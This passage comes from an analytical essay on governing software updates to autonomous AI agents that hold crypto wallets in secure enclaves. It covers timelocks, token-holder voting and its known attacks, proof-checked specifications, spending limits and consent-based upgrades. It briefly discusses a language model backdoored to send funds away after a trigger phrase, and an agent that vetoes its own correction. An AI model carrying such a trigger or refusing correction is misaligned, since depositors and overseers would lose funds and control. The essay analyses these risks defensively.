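|---|---|---|
| Exit window for ordinary upgrades | At least 7 days, for upgrades from outside the Security Council | At least 30 days, even if token holders voted for the upgrade |
| Upgrades without delay | The Security Council can make them | Only for bugs detected on the blockchain |
| Security Council | At least 8 members, of whom 75% must agree | If there is one, it can act only on such bugs |

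These are exit windows, so the delays have to be longer. With a 3-day withdrawal queue, an agent would need a 10-day timelock to match Stage 1 and a 33-day timelock to match Stage 2. (The April 2026 update lowered the time for disputing false withdrawals at Stage 1 from seven days to five, which is a separate requirement.)

The council's members should come from different companies and jurisdictions, and the public should know their names or pseudonyms. L2BEAT counts all of an organization's accounts on the council as one member, so Lit's four signers would count as one.

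Stage 2 would be hard for an agent to reach. It allows instant fixes only for bugs that a program can detect, such as when two valid proofs contradict each other. A smart contract can't detect that an enclave program leaks its wallet key, or that a language model has started to trust the wrong people, so an agent that met the standard would have to wait 30 days to fix almost any bug.

Few rollups meet even the Stage 1 standard for upgrades. Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, examined L2BEAT's data on 129 projects and found that about 86% allowed instant upgrades with no exit window. In about half, the operators could freeze withdrawals.

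L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) describes how some of the councils work. On Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, a regular upgrade takes roughly 17 days, but nine of the council's twelve members, acting together, can upgrade everything with no delay. Most members are technically skilled and check proposals with their own tools, so the council's actions take at least 24 hours on average. This is slow for an emergency, and users can't rely on it as notice because no rule requires it. Taiko encrypts its council's emergency proposals until they take effect so that attackers don't learn about a bug before it is fixed, but users can't see the changes in advance either. Taiko's team chose all nine members of its council, some of whom are Taiko employees.

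Scroll's team unilaterally disbanded its council, which gave the team sole authority over upgrades. L2BEAT thought the standard 7-day delay was too short for this change and would have preferred at least 30 days. That seems right, because users can judge the new code in an ordinary upgrade, but this change affected who would choose every later version, and nobody could review those versions in advance.

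A project's stage is weak evidence of its code's quality. In a longer explainer, also called *The Stages Framework*, L2BEAT warns that a team can easily launch a very unsafe Stage 2 project. Similarly, delaying an agent's updates gives people time to find a backdoor but doesn't ensure that anyone looks for one.

### Commitments longer than the delay

Depositors can leave because their agreement with the agent lets them, but other people who rely on the agent may have no such right. Suppose a company lends $100,000 for 30 days to an agent whose code will repay the loan on the last day. The day after the loan starts, the developer announces a new version that will take effect in 7 days. The lender reads the new code and sees that it won't repay the loan, but can't demand the money early, so the warning doesn't help prevent the loss.

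The delay would have to be long enough for the old code to finish what it had promised. Let D be the delay and L the length of an agreement, both in days. If the developer announces a change on day s, the new code takes over on day s + D. Any agreement made before the announcement ends by day s + L at the latest. The old code is therefore sure to complete it if

s + L ≤ s + D, or simply D ≥ L

People who make agreements after an update is announced can see the pending change and decide whether to accept the risk. To protect people who made agreements earlier, the delay should be at least as long as the agent's longest commitment. With a 7-day delay and 30-day loans, the agent could run new code for up to 23 days of a loan made just before an announcement.

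A lender protected by this rule doesn't have to watch for updates during the loan, since even an update announced on the first day would take effect only after the loan ends. Before lending, though, they need to check that no update is already pending.

A developer can also follow the rule by having the agent refuse any agreement longer than its delay. This is often more practical, because an agent that signs one-year contracts would otherwise need a one-year timelock, which would dangerously delay security fixes. Another option is to put collateral for the loan in a separate smart contract that the agent's new code can't change. Collateral also helps if the operator switches the agent off before the repayment date, which an update delay can't prevent.

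Open-ended deposits have no last day, so no finite delay satisfies the rule for them. Their owners depend on being able to withdraw.

The agent itself can't use the delay to escape an update. Its wallet and accounts pass to whatever code is on the approved list, and version 1 can't move them out of version 2's reach. A developer could write version 1 to transfer everything to a successor it chooses when it detects an unwelcome update, but that would be another update path, with no delay unless the developer added one. A timelock therefore makes an agent safer to deal with but doesn't reduce its developer's control over it.

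### A week before or a week after

A waiting period protects depositors only if it comes before the new code can act. The documentation for Shade Agents includes waiting periods that meet this condition and others that don't. In this framework, a contract on NEAR controls which enclaves may use the agent's wallet. Once an enclave registers with a valid attestation, the contract lets it request signatures from a separate network that holds the signing keys.

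NEAR's *Agent Contract* describes a typical upgrade to version 2.0 agents. The contract's owner approves the new measurements, gives operators a transition period of perhaps a week to switch to the new code, and then removes the old measurements. Operators can run the new code during the transition period, whereas a notice period of the same length would make them wait until it ended.

| | Notice period | Transition period |
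|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The owner announces the new version | The owner approves the new version |
| Days 0 to 7 | Only the old version can use the wallet, and depositors can leave | Both versions can use the wallet, and operators switch over |
| Day 7 | The new version can use the wallet | The old version loses access |

The transition period lets operators update their machines without stopping the agent, but it gives depositors no time to withdraw before new code takes effect. By default, anyone with an approved processor can run an approved version and register it, so new code could be using the wallet minutes after the owner approves it. The old version also stays usable for another week, even if the upgrade fixes a security flaw.

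NEAR's *Key Components*, which documents an earlier version of the framework, suggests that developers put a grace period or cooldown on the owner's account, so that depositors who are uncomfortable with new code can withdraw before it takes effect. Developers could still do this with version 2.0, since they can edit the contract and choose its owner. They could also follow a week's notice with a week's transition period.

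A developer who adds a notice period for new code measurements should apply the same period to new processors. The owner also controls the list of physical processors that may run the agent, and adding one that the owner can physically access would make the hardware attacks described earlier possible. Removals can take effect at once, because removing a version or a processor can halt the agent but can't let the owner direct its actions.

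NEAR stopped maintaining the framework after 19 April 2026, less than two months after releasing version 2.0. According to NEAR's *Shade Agents (deprecated)*, the code remains open source, but teams that use it should expect to make any fixes themselves. Each team's depositors would then have to review fixes that perhaps no other project uses.

### A delay that gives control to people

A timelock can also transfer control from an agent to people after a wait. *TEE-Hardened Autonomous Agent Wallet with Simplicity Pre-Execution* (laz1m0v, 2026) proposes such a design for Bitcoin, called PRECOP. A language model suggests payments, and an AWS Nitro enclave holds the wallet key and signs only payments that obey fixed spending rules. Because the money would be stuck if the enclave failed permanently, the design lets a multisig of human administrators spend it without the enclave after 144 blocks,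 or about 24 hours.

Bitcoin enforces the wait with an instruction called OP_CHECKSEQUENCEVERIFY, which counts the blocks since the coins last moved. The instruction cannot detect whether the enclave has failed, so if coins stay where they are for 144 blocks, or about a day, the administrators can spend them even if the enclave is still working. Moving the coins restarts the count, so to keep the administrators out, the enclave would have to send all its coins to itself at least once a day and pay a transaction fee each time.

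An operator with enough administrators on their side can then take the money by switching off the enclave and waiting a day. Normally the power to halt an agent isn't enough to steer it, but with this fallback, halting the agent also gives the operator control of everything in its wallet. An ordinary timelock starts with a public announcement, but the only public sign here is that some coins haven't moved, which also happens when an agent has nothing to buy.

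A companion post, *Letting Untrusted LLMs Sign Bitcoin Batches*, drops the delay. Its recovery path needs only one person's signature, so that person can move all the funds at any time. The same person must also approve each batch of transactions before the enclave signs it.

Both versions suit their purpose of protecting people's own money from a model that has been hijacked or makes mistakes. The owner wants to be able to get the money back. If it belonged to outside depositors, a fallback that could only return their deposits would be safer, but Bitcoin's current scripting language can't check where a payment goes. With the original 144-block fallback, depositors could be sure only that the administrators can't use it to spend coins that have moved within the past day.

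## Updates decided by token-holder vote

A timelock gives people notice of an update, but the developer still chooses the update. Some blockchain projects give that choice to the holders of a token, a digital asset that carries votes and that anyone can buy. The holders form a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes that DAOs oversee AI agents of all kinds, so that "a collective vision" guides how society adopts them.

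Token-holder votes are attractive for an agent in an enclave because people in general could still correct the agent while its operator could not alter it. The fourth of the five independence claims would then be true, but only if the operator can't win the vote, even with help from everyone the operator can sway.

### From a proposal to new code

Suppose a voting contract owns the agent's approved-code list. An update then goes like this:

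1. The developer publishes the source code of version 2 and submits the proposal "add measurement B" to the voting contract.
2. The contract takes a snapshot, which records how many tokens each account holds at a set moment.
3. Holders vote for several days, with one vote per token. A holder can also delegate, which means lending their votes to someone else.
4. The proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against and reaches the quorum, a minimum number of votes.
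5. After a delay, anyone can trigger the result, and the voting contract adds B to the list, so that version 2 can get the agent's keys.

Because the contract carries out the result, a developer who loses the vote can't ignore it. Some DAOs lack this safeguard. In two of the 48 large Ethereum DAOs that Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), holders elect a council in a vote held off the blockchain, and the outgoing members must hand over the council's multisig themselves. If an agent's holders voted off the blockchain, whoever held the multisig would still control updates and could ignore the result.

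A binding vote also controls only the list that the voting contract owns. If token holders voted on Lit's application list, for instance, Phala's signers would still have their power over the operating system.

### A developer with 15% of the tokens

Suppose the agent's token has 1,000,000 units and the developer holds 150,000 of them, or 15%. In a typical vote, turnout is 25%, so holders cast 250,000 votes. If the developer votes with every token, it casts 60% of the votes and can pass any update even if every other voter objects.

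In general, a developer who holds a share h of the tokens casts a share h/t of the votes when turnout is t. The developer wins a simple majority alone if

h/t > 1/2, or t < 2h

| Turnout | Developer's share of the votes | Wins a simple majority alone | Wins a two-thirds majority alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | 60% | Yes | No |
| 30% | 50% | No | No |
| 40% | 37.5% | No | No |

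The other holders could easily outvote the developer if more of them voted. They have 850,000 tokens and need to cast just over 150,000 votes, about 18% of their tokens. When overall turnout is 25%, they cast only about 12% of their tokens, so the developer wins.

A quorum may help, depending on which votes count toward it. Suppose the quorum is 200,000 votes of any kind. The developer's 150,000 votes fall short of it, so the update fails if its opponents don't vote. If they cast 100,000 votes against it, the total exceeds the quorum and the update passes. A contract can avoid this by counting only votes in favor, so that the developer needs 50,000 votes from other people. But an honest update would then need the support of 80% of voters at normal turnout, and an urgent fix might fail because too few people noticed the vote.

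Outsiders may not know that the developer has 15%. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 34 let holders register to vote anonymously, which makes it hard to tell whether one person controls several accounts.

### Measured turnout and concentration

The 25% turnout in the example is realistic. *QOC DAO* (2025) cites participation as low as 20–30% of token holders on critical votes. Turnout is also limited in DAOs where people have to register tokens before voting with them. Pahari and colleagues studied 36 such DAOs as part of their sample, using blockchain data from September 2025, and found that on average holders had registered only 21% of the outstanding tokens. Outstanding tokens exclude those in the DAO's treasury and those that employees and investors have not yet fully earned. One DAO in the sample governs Botto, an AI artist whose token holders vote on which of its images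 to sell. Holders had registered about 34% of all Botto tokens.

Apathy explains only part of the low turnout. Many people keep their tokens at an exchange or lend them out through a smart contract, and often can't vote with them there. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending contracts held more tokens than were registered for voting.

Voting power is also concentrated. In 39 of the 48 DAOs, the ten largest token holders had more than half of it. *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (Tchuente, 2026) measured votes cast in 136 DAOs from 2020 to 2022. The three largest voters cast a median of 89% of the votes in a quarter, and a mean of 70%. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) reports that on Uniswap, one of the largest DAOs, the biggest voter cast 46% of the votes on average between September 2020 and April 2022, although concentration fell gradually over that time. *Evaluating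 DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) cites a study in which 17 of 21 voting systems were controlled by fewer than ten participants.

These figures show that a few people usually decide, but not whether the developer is one of them. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) comes closer to answering this, reporting that in 7.54% of 872 DAOs, contributors such as project owners, administrators and developers had enough votes on average to steer the DAO alone. Insiders therefore seldom seem to have outright control. But where ten holders have most of the votes, a developer with 15% may need to persuade only one or two early investors.

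Delegation is a popular remedy that can make the concentration of voting power worse. It lets busy token holders lend their votes to someone who follows the proposals. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) finds that delegation should raise turnout but often increases inequality in practice. In a fifth of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, the ten largest delegates' share of the votes exceeded that of the ten largest direct voters by more than five percentage points. On Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the gap was 19.5 points.

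The other remedy, staking, requires holders to lock up their tokens before they can vote. This deters people from buying tokens, passing a harmful proposal and then selling immediately, and Pahari and colleagues found no such attack on any DAO that used it. However, some DAOs reward holders for locking tokens for up to four years, and many holders prefer to give their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them, passes on most of the income and keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, has 53% of the voting power at the exchange Curve, and another, Aura, has 65% at Balancer. If an agent's token worked this way, a single intermediary could alter the agent even if its operator could not.

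Frequent updates also strain voters. Tchuente found that the number of active voters rises roughly in line with the number of proposals until a DAO has about nine proposals a quarter, and only about half as fast beyond that. This is a correlation, and quarters with many proposals may be unusual in other ways. Still, a developer who releases a new version every week would put 13 proposals to a vote each quarter, and could expect each to get less scrutiny.

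### How attackers have won votes

Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In ten of them, the attackers bought tokens on the open market, which instantly gave them votes that they used to steal the treasury. Three of the best-known attackers to capture a DAO's vote each exploited a different step of the process.

Beanstalk, a project that issued a currency meant to stay at one dollar, lost about $182 million on 17 April 2022. It gave votes to anyone who deposited money, and two thirds of the votes could pass an emergency proposal one day after somebody submitted it. The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets to themselves, waited a day, and took out about $1 billion in flash loans, which a borrower has to repay within the same blockchain transaction. In that one transaction they deposited the money, received more than two thirds of the votes, passed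 the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loans. They kept about $76 million. The attack worked because Beanstalk counted votes as they stood at that moment. If it had counted only the votes people held before the proposal was submitted, the borrowed money would have carried no votes.

On 20 May 2023, an attacker took over Tornado Cash's DAO. Nobody could change the contracts that pooled users' money, but a separate voting contract still controlled other parts of the project, including tokens that holders had locked up to vote. The attacker proposed a change, claiming it used the same logic as a proposal that had already passed. Voters approved it without noticing an added function that let the attacker delete the proposal's code. After the vote, the attacker deleted that code and put different code at the same address. The voting contract ran the new code, which gave the attacker 1.2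 million votes, compared with about 700,000 legitimate ones. The attacker withdrew about 483,000 of the locked tokens, worth roughly $2 million, and then proposed giving up the extra votes, which the DAO accepted within a week.

In this case the voters had approved an address instead of the code at that address. Ethereum has since restricted the deletion of contracts, so code can no longer be swapped this way. An agent's voters would approve a measurement, which prevents such a swap unless the measured file identifies a program by a label that can later be pointed at a different program.

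In July 2024, a group called the Golden Boys, led by a trader known as Humpy, wanted the DAO of Compound, a lending service, to put 499,000 of its COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into a product the group had created. Earlier attempts had failed, but on 28 July the proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Compound has issued 10 million tokens, so less than 7% of them were enough to pass it. The contract counted every vote correctly, and the group needed no technical trick because turnout was low. A two-day delay before execution gave opponents time to negotiate, and Humpy agreed to cancel the transfer in return for a plan to share Compound's income with token holders.

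Someone who wants votes may be able to rent them instead of buying tokens. LobbyFi is a market where token holders rent out their votes. In April 2025 one user paid 5 ether, then worth less than $10,000, for about 19 million votes in an Arbitrum DAO election. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million. A snapshot of token holdings doesn't prevent this, because the owners held the tokens the whole time.

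None of these four DAOs governed an AI agent, but an agent's voting contract could have any of the same weaknesses. An attacker would also gain more than a single payment, because adding one measurement to the approved-code list would give them all of the agent's keys.

### What voters can check

The proposal "add measurement B" shows voters a hash, typically 32 bytes long, and they can't learn from it what version 2 does. *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (Stiehle, Inozemtsev and Weber, 2026) describes a voting process for smart contracts that deals with this problem. The proposal identifies an exact state of the source code. Each voter downloads that code, builds it, runs private tests and then votes. A registry contract deploys the approved version at an address computed from a hash of the contract's setup code. Different setup code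 would get a different address, so voters can confirm that the contract in use is the one they tested.

An agent's voters could do much the same if they can rebuild the enclave program and get measurement B. Stiehle and colleagues write that this is easy to achieve by packaging the build environment in a container. But the developers of most deployments that Wilde and colleagues examined had not published what outsiders need to check a build.

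The design by Stiehle and colleagues also assumes that the voters are organizations that cooperate without fully trusting each other, each with its own engineers and something to lose. Someone with 100 of the 1,000,000 tokens has no engineers, and their vote will almost never change the result, so they have little reason to spend a day reading code.

Token holders who don't read the code themselves can rely on an auditor or on a delegate who reads it for them. An auditor's report can include measurement B, and a reproducible build lets anyone confirm that the audited source produces it. Voters then have to judge only the auditor, which is easier than judging the code. They should still ask who pays the auditor, since it is often the developer, and whether delegates explain their votes. The developer also keeps an advantage by writing the proposals, because voters can reject version 2 but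 few of them could write a better one.

A new language model is harder to judge than new code. A model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can work out how it will act by reading them. If the enclave loads the model itself, a hash can show that the agent will use the same model voters tested. But tests only show how the model behaves in the situations the testers thought of. A developer could train a model to manage money sensibly until it reads a certain phrase, and then to send the money away. An auditor could run the old and new models on a year of the agent's past decisions and report where they differ. This would probably catch a model that is careless or takes too much risk, but it would miss one with a secret trigger.

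### Common control in US law

US legislators have also tried to define when nobody controls a system that people can change by voting. U.S. Congress' *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* (2025), which the House of Representatives passed, would let a blockchain system qualify as "mature" if no person or group under common control runs it. Insiders could then sell their tokens more freely, among other effects. The criteria include the following:

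- No person or group under common control has unilateral authority to control the system or materially alter how it works.
- None can direct 20% or more of the outstanding voting power.
- None has special permissions over the system, except to fix errors, maintain it or deal with security risks, and then only with the agreement of its voters.
- No issuer or insider owns 20% or more of the tokens.

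The developer in the example is below both 20% limits, even though they cast 60% of the votes. Whether they also meet the first criterion is debatable, because they can alter the agent alone in practice, but only because many other holders don't vote. The bill measures voting power against all outstanding votes, whereas winning requires a majority of the votes cast. A 20% limit therefore prevents a holder from winning alone only if turnout is at least 40%.

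The bill also provides that a decentralized governance system does not itself count as a person or a group under common control. Without this rule, every voting system might count as controlled by its own voters. Members who agree to act in concert are no longer treated as separate from the DAO.

The U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, in the version Senate Republicans released in July 2026, is less definite because it leaves the meaning of "coordinated control" to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026), the SEC would have to focus on activities relevant to actual control when deciding who acts in concert. Two members who merely attend the same conferences should therefore not count as acting in concert. An official summary, the U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section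 Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), adds that limited emergency security measures don't amount to coordinated control if the rules define them in advance and no single actor dominates them. The Senate text also classes anyone who owns at least 10% of certain tokens as a "related person", which limits their ability to resell. The developer with 15% could therefore be a related person without having control in the legal sense.

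Neither version is law. The Senate Banking Committee advanced the bill 15 to 9 in May 2026 (Office of Senator Mike Crapo, *Senate Banking Committee Approves Bipartisan Digital Asset Legislation with Crapo Support*). On 15 September, a vote to advance it in the full Senate failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes needed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). That vote was procedural, so the bill remained pending (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). In mid-November, Daodu was still asking whether it could pass before January (*Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026).

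Even if the bill passes, its test would be poorly suited to an agent. The House version requires a mature system to operate solely by transparent rules in its source code. A voting contract and a list of approved code could meet that requirement, but an agent that acts on a language model's judgment probably could not.

### When a vote protects an agent

Token-holder votes let people fix the agent's bugs, which they can't do with an immutable image. Voting also spreads responsibility over many holders, so a thief can't take control by stealing one key, and a court can't do so by ordering one company to sign. However, a developer whose harmful update passes can say that the holders chose it.

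A vote can also make capture expensive. Suppose a stranger wants to pass a hostile update in the example, and all 250,000 of the usual votes go against it. The stranger needs just over 250,000 tokens, which cost about $1 million at $4 each, or more if the buying drives up the price. If the agent's wallet contains $5 million, the attack pays even if the tokens are worthless afterwards. If it contains $500,000, the attack pays only if the stranger can resell most of the tokens. A vote therefore deters strangers when

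price of the winning votes − resale value of the tokens > what the new code could take

Deposits can grow faster than the token's price, so an agent that was safe at launch may become worth attacking. Renting votes instead of buying them drastically lowers the left-hand side of the formula. The formula also gives no protection against the developer in the example, who already has enough votes to win without buying any.

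The operator cannot alter the agent if other token holders reliably outvote the operator and its allies, and if some of those holders can tell a bad update from a good one. An agent run for a dozen companies, each with a similar share of the votes and its own engineers, could meet both conditions. An agent whose token trades mostly among speculators probably would not meet them.

Voting also delays fixes when the current code has a flaw. In Phala's recommended setup, even removing a compromised measurement has to wait for the timelock to expire, and a vote would add several days before that wait begins.

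The token holders who vote on updates may not have money deposited with the agent, which gives depositors another reason for caution. Suppose the agent charges depositors 1% a year and pays the income to token holders. An update that raises the fee to 20% would benefit every holder who has no deposit. These holders could pass it in an honest vote with full turnout, even if the operator voted against it.

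## Updates limited by a specification or by the consent of those affected

If a rule capped an agent's fee at 1% and no update could remove that rule, token holders could not vote to raise the fee to 20%. Signers, timelocks and votes don't provide such a rule, since each lets any code through once enough people agree or enough time passes. The argument from update paths relies on updates being unrestricted in this way, because its third premise is that an update path lets some person choose the agent's code. A developer can restrict that choice by fixing in advance what every version must do, or by letting the agent or its users refuse a new version.

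### Fixing the specification instead of the code

*Specification is Law* (Antonino, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to restrict updates to Ethereum smart contracts. A contract's creator writes a specification that states precisely what each function must do, and can't change it afterwards. The creator can still replace the code, but only with code that provably meets the specification.

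One of their examples is a contract that stores people's ether. Its specification requires that after a withdrawal, the contract's total and the caller's balance have both fallen by the amount withdrawn, and nobody else's balance has changed. An upgrade works like this:

1. The creator sends the new code to a service called the trusted deployer.
2. The deployer checks that the code has the same stored variables and public functions as the specification.
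3. It runs solc-verify, a program that tries to prove that every function meets its conditions on every possible input.
4. If the proof succeeds, the deployer switches the contract's proxy to the new code. The proxy takes this instruction only from the deployer.

Antonino and colleagues tested the checks on 50 versions of token contracts from 12 public repositories. The contracts implemented ERC20 or ERC1155, two widely used Ethereum standards. Each check took less than ten seconds on a laptop. The tool found errors in 12 versions and gave an inconclusive result for one.

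One of those errors shows the risk of fixing a specification permanently. An ERC20 token holder can give someone else an allowance to spend, and the specification required every payment to reduce it. Programmers often use the largest possible number to mean an unlimited allowance, and the exchange Uniswap's code did not reduce an allowance of that size, so the tool rejected the code. If the creator leaves such a feature out of the specification, no later version can have it, even if every user wants it.

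The guarantee also depends on whoever runs the deployer, since they could install code without checking it. The check can't run on Ethereum because a proof takes more computation than fits in a block. Antonino and colleagues were building a deployer that runs in an enclave, but users would then need to know who can update the deployer.

Another gap is that the conditions apply only to function calls that finish successfully, so a new version in which every withdrawal fails would meet the specification for withdrawals. The creator couldn't use an upgrade to steal the deposits, but could use one to lock them up and demand payment for releasing them.

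An agent's developer could adopt this design by giving control of the approved-code list to a proof checker in an enclave. The developer would submit version 2 with a proof that it meets the specification, and the checker would add measurement B to the list only if the proof was valid. A depositor has to read the specification only once, as long as nobody can change the specification or the checker.

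### What proofs cost now

Until recently, proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines that took experts years to specify and verify.

AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs that its model Claude wrote about 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs establish that each of 239 test programs built from the libraries exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB. They run to about 180 million lines, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic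 развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports. Nobody has to read those lines, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that this makes an AI's tendency to invent things harmless here, since the AI just has to try again.

Such proofs could rule out many accidental leaks of an agent's keys. They wouldn't stop a dishonest developer, because a program that emails the wallet key to its developer also exits normally.

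A specification for an agent would have to cover what the program does with its secrets. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved such properties for the code that encrypts messages in the app Signal, including that stealing a key doesn't expose earlier messages. Their system accepts an AI-written proof only if it matches a specification that people have approved. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines that users must take on trust. That is a lot to read compared with Miller's prototype of a shared approved-code list, which had fewer than 1,000 lines. However, proofs about other programs could reuse the part of the 26,000 lines that describes how the processor works.

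Anthropic's proofs are for RISC-V processors and Chaudhuri and colleagues' are for Arm, so none of them covers an Intel or AMD enclave, which runs x86 code. But *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. A proof about code assumes that the hardware works as specified, so it doesn't protect an agent from the physical attacks described earlier.

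As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the specification become the main danger. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI system that had to formalize the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement became vacuously true and could be proved. A developer could do this on purpose. If a specification protects deposits only under a condition that can never hold, every program meets it, including one that steals the deposits.

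### A fixed program around a replaceable model

Nobody knows how to write a full specification for a language model's behavior, but a developer can put the model inside a program that has one. For example, a fixed outer program could hold an agent's wallet key and sign a transfer only if the recipient is on a fixed list and the day's transfers total at most 1% of the balance. The model inside proposes the transfers, and the developer can replace the model at any time. The PRECOP wallet for Bitcoin divides the work in a similar way. Such checks are useful because a model's output can vary from run to run and nobody can reverse a blockchain transaction. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reviews 317 works and proposes a standard record of these checks.

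Suppose the developer installs a hostile model that spends the maximum every day. After n days, the share of the balance it has spent is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Days until somebody stops it | Share of the balance spent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 7 | 6.8% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 365 | 97% |

Like a timelock, the limit therefore gives depositors time to leave, but it doesn't delay improvements to the model. Depositors must be able to withdraw without the model's approval, and their withdrawals must not count toward the 1%, or the limit would block them too.

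The list of recipients is harder to get right. Suppose it includes an exchange, so that the agent can trade. The developer could issue a worthless token, offer it on the exchange at a high price and install a model that buys it. Every payment would go to an approved address, but the developer would end up with the money. The outer program could allow only certain assets, at prices close to the market's, but it would then depend on whoever reports the prices. Anyone who can add recipients later can also add their own address.

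The outer program must also keep a record of what it has spent. Otherwise, an operator could restore a copy of the disk from that morning and have the program spend the day's 1% again. A counter that can only go up helps detect this. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) explains that on SGX, nobody can delete such a counter and recreate it with a lower value on the same machine. A simpler solution is to keep the money in a smart contract that enforces both limits. Even an attacker who extracts the agent's key from the enclave can then spend only 1% a day, and only at listed addresses.

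Within these limits, whoever picks the model still decides which recipients get paid, when and how much, and can also make the agent do nothing. If the agent posts on social media or votes, the spending limits don't restrict those activities. It would be accurate to say that the operator can't spend more than 1% a day or pay anyone who isn't on the list, but does control how the agent invests. The update key is then something like a residual right in Grossman and Hart's sense.

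Extending the specification to the investments themselves would be harder. A program can check whether a transaction's recipient is on a list, but it has no comparable test for whether an investment is prudent. If the developer could write an exact test for good decisions, ordinary software could search for decisions that pass it, and the agent would hardly need a language model.

The outer program could apply an approximate test, such as requiring a new model to agree with the old one on 95% of 1,000 past decisions. That would keep out a careless replacement, but a hostile model could pass and then misbehave in situations the test didn't include. Requiring 100% agreement wouldn't solve this, and it would exclude a model that corrects the old one's mistakes.

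### When the agent has to agree

An agent could instead decide for itself which code may succeed it. If version 1 seals its keys to its own measurement, version 2 can get them only from version 1, so no person can complete the update without the agent. The developer proposes version 2, and the model in version 1 reviews the proposal. If the model agrees, version 1 checks version 2's quote and sends it the keys.

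However, the developer shaped the agent whose consent is required. The prompt might include a line telling it to accept anything the developer recommends. Outsiders could find that line if the developer published the prompt, but they couldn't find the same tendency if it came from the model's training. And if the model runs on an outside company's servers, as TEE_HEE's did, that company can return a "yes" regardless of the model's answer.

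Even an agent with sound judgment is at a disadvantage, because the operator controls its machine. The operator can save a copy of the agent's disk, propose a bad update and, if the agent refuses, restore the copy and try different wording. Unlike a human signer, the restored agent wouldn't remember having refused. The operator needs only one acceptance, because the updated version has the keys from then on. Suppose the agent rejects bad updates 99% of the time and each attempt is independent. The operator then has a 50% chance of success within 69 attempts and a 95% chance within 300.

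The agent could record every proposal on a blockchain and consider only one a month. This would reduce the operator's chance of success to about 11% a year, which is still high if the wallet contains a lot of money.

An agent with a veto can also refuse an update that it needs. The veto is least reliable when the agent's judgment most needs correcting, because the agent uses that same judgment to evaluate the update. For example, the Spore.fun agent that adopted "Betty's token" after people flooded its feed might have treated an update that removed the token as an attack.

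Depositors may accept this risk if they can withdraw their money at any time. People who never chose to deal with the agent, such as someone it falsely accuses, have no such remedy. An agent that can harm outsiders shouldn't be able to refuse correction unless somebody can halt it.

The emergency button described earlier, which can only return deposits, would be enough. But whoever holds it can threaten to press it unless the agent accepts an update, so the operator shouldn't hold it.

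### When each user has to agree

The people who rely on the agent could have the veto instead. *Keys in the Clouds* (2018) presents a service that stores its users' cryptographic keys in an enclave. When the developer releases a new version, the old enclave passes a user's keys to it only after that user authorizes the upgrade. An agent could do the same if it kept a separate account for each depositor.

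Under a timelock, a depositor who misses the announcement of an update gets the new code, but if the update needs their consent, they stay with the old code. That protects them from a hostile update, but it also leaves them with any bug the update would have fixed. Some of an agent's possessions, such as its Twitter account, can't be divided between versions when only some of its users accept an update.

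Signal uses enclaves in a way that looks like consent by each user. Its servers help people find which of their contacts use the app, and do the matching in an enclave so that Signal can't see anyone's address book. *Technology preview* (moxie0, 2017), which announced the service, explains that the app checks that the enclave is running the expected published code before sending any contacts. Anyone can rebuild that code and compare measurements. If Signal put different code in the enclave, apps that expected the old measurement would not send it contacts.

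In practice, the app makes this decision for the user, and Signal writes the app. When the security group V12 found flaws in Signal's enclave code and used one to extract a private key, Signal fixed them on its servers. CyberInsider told readers that they didn't need to take any steps. Apps that check the measurement have to accept a new one after such a fix, but their users don't decide anything. This is convenient and quick, and speed matters when a key is exposed. But users can veto an update only if they use an app from someone other than Signal, or read each new version before installing it. A company that depends on an agent could get a veto by writing its own client and having its engineers approve each measurement.

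Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI requests too large for a phone. It records the measurement of every version of the server software in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers running a logged version can read it. Apple therefore can't secretly run special software to spy on one person.

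The log doesn't let users refuse a version and keep using the service. Apple alone decides what to add, and a new version can start handling requests as soon as it is in the log. Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish the software for inspection, so a version may be in use for weeks before researchers can read it. A log like this would deter secret changes to an agent, but it wouldn't give depositors time to withdraw before new code gets access to the keys.

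### Successors with new keys

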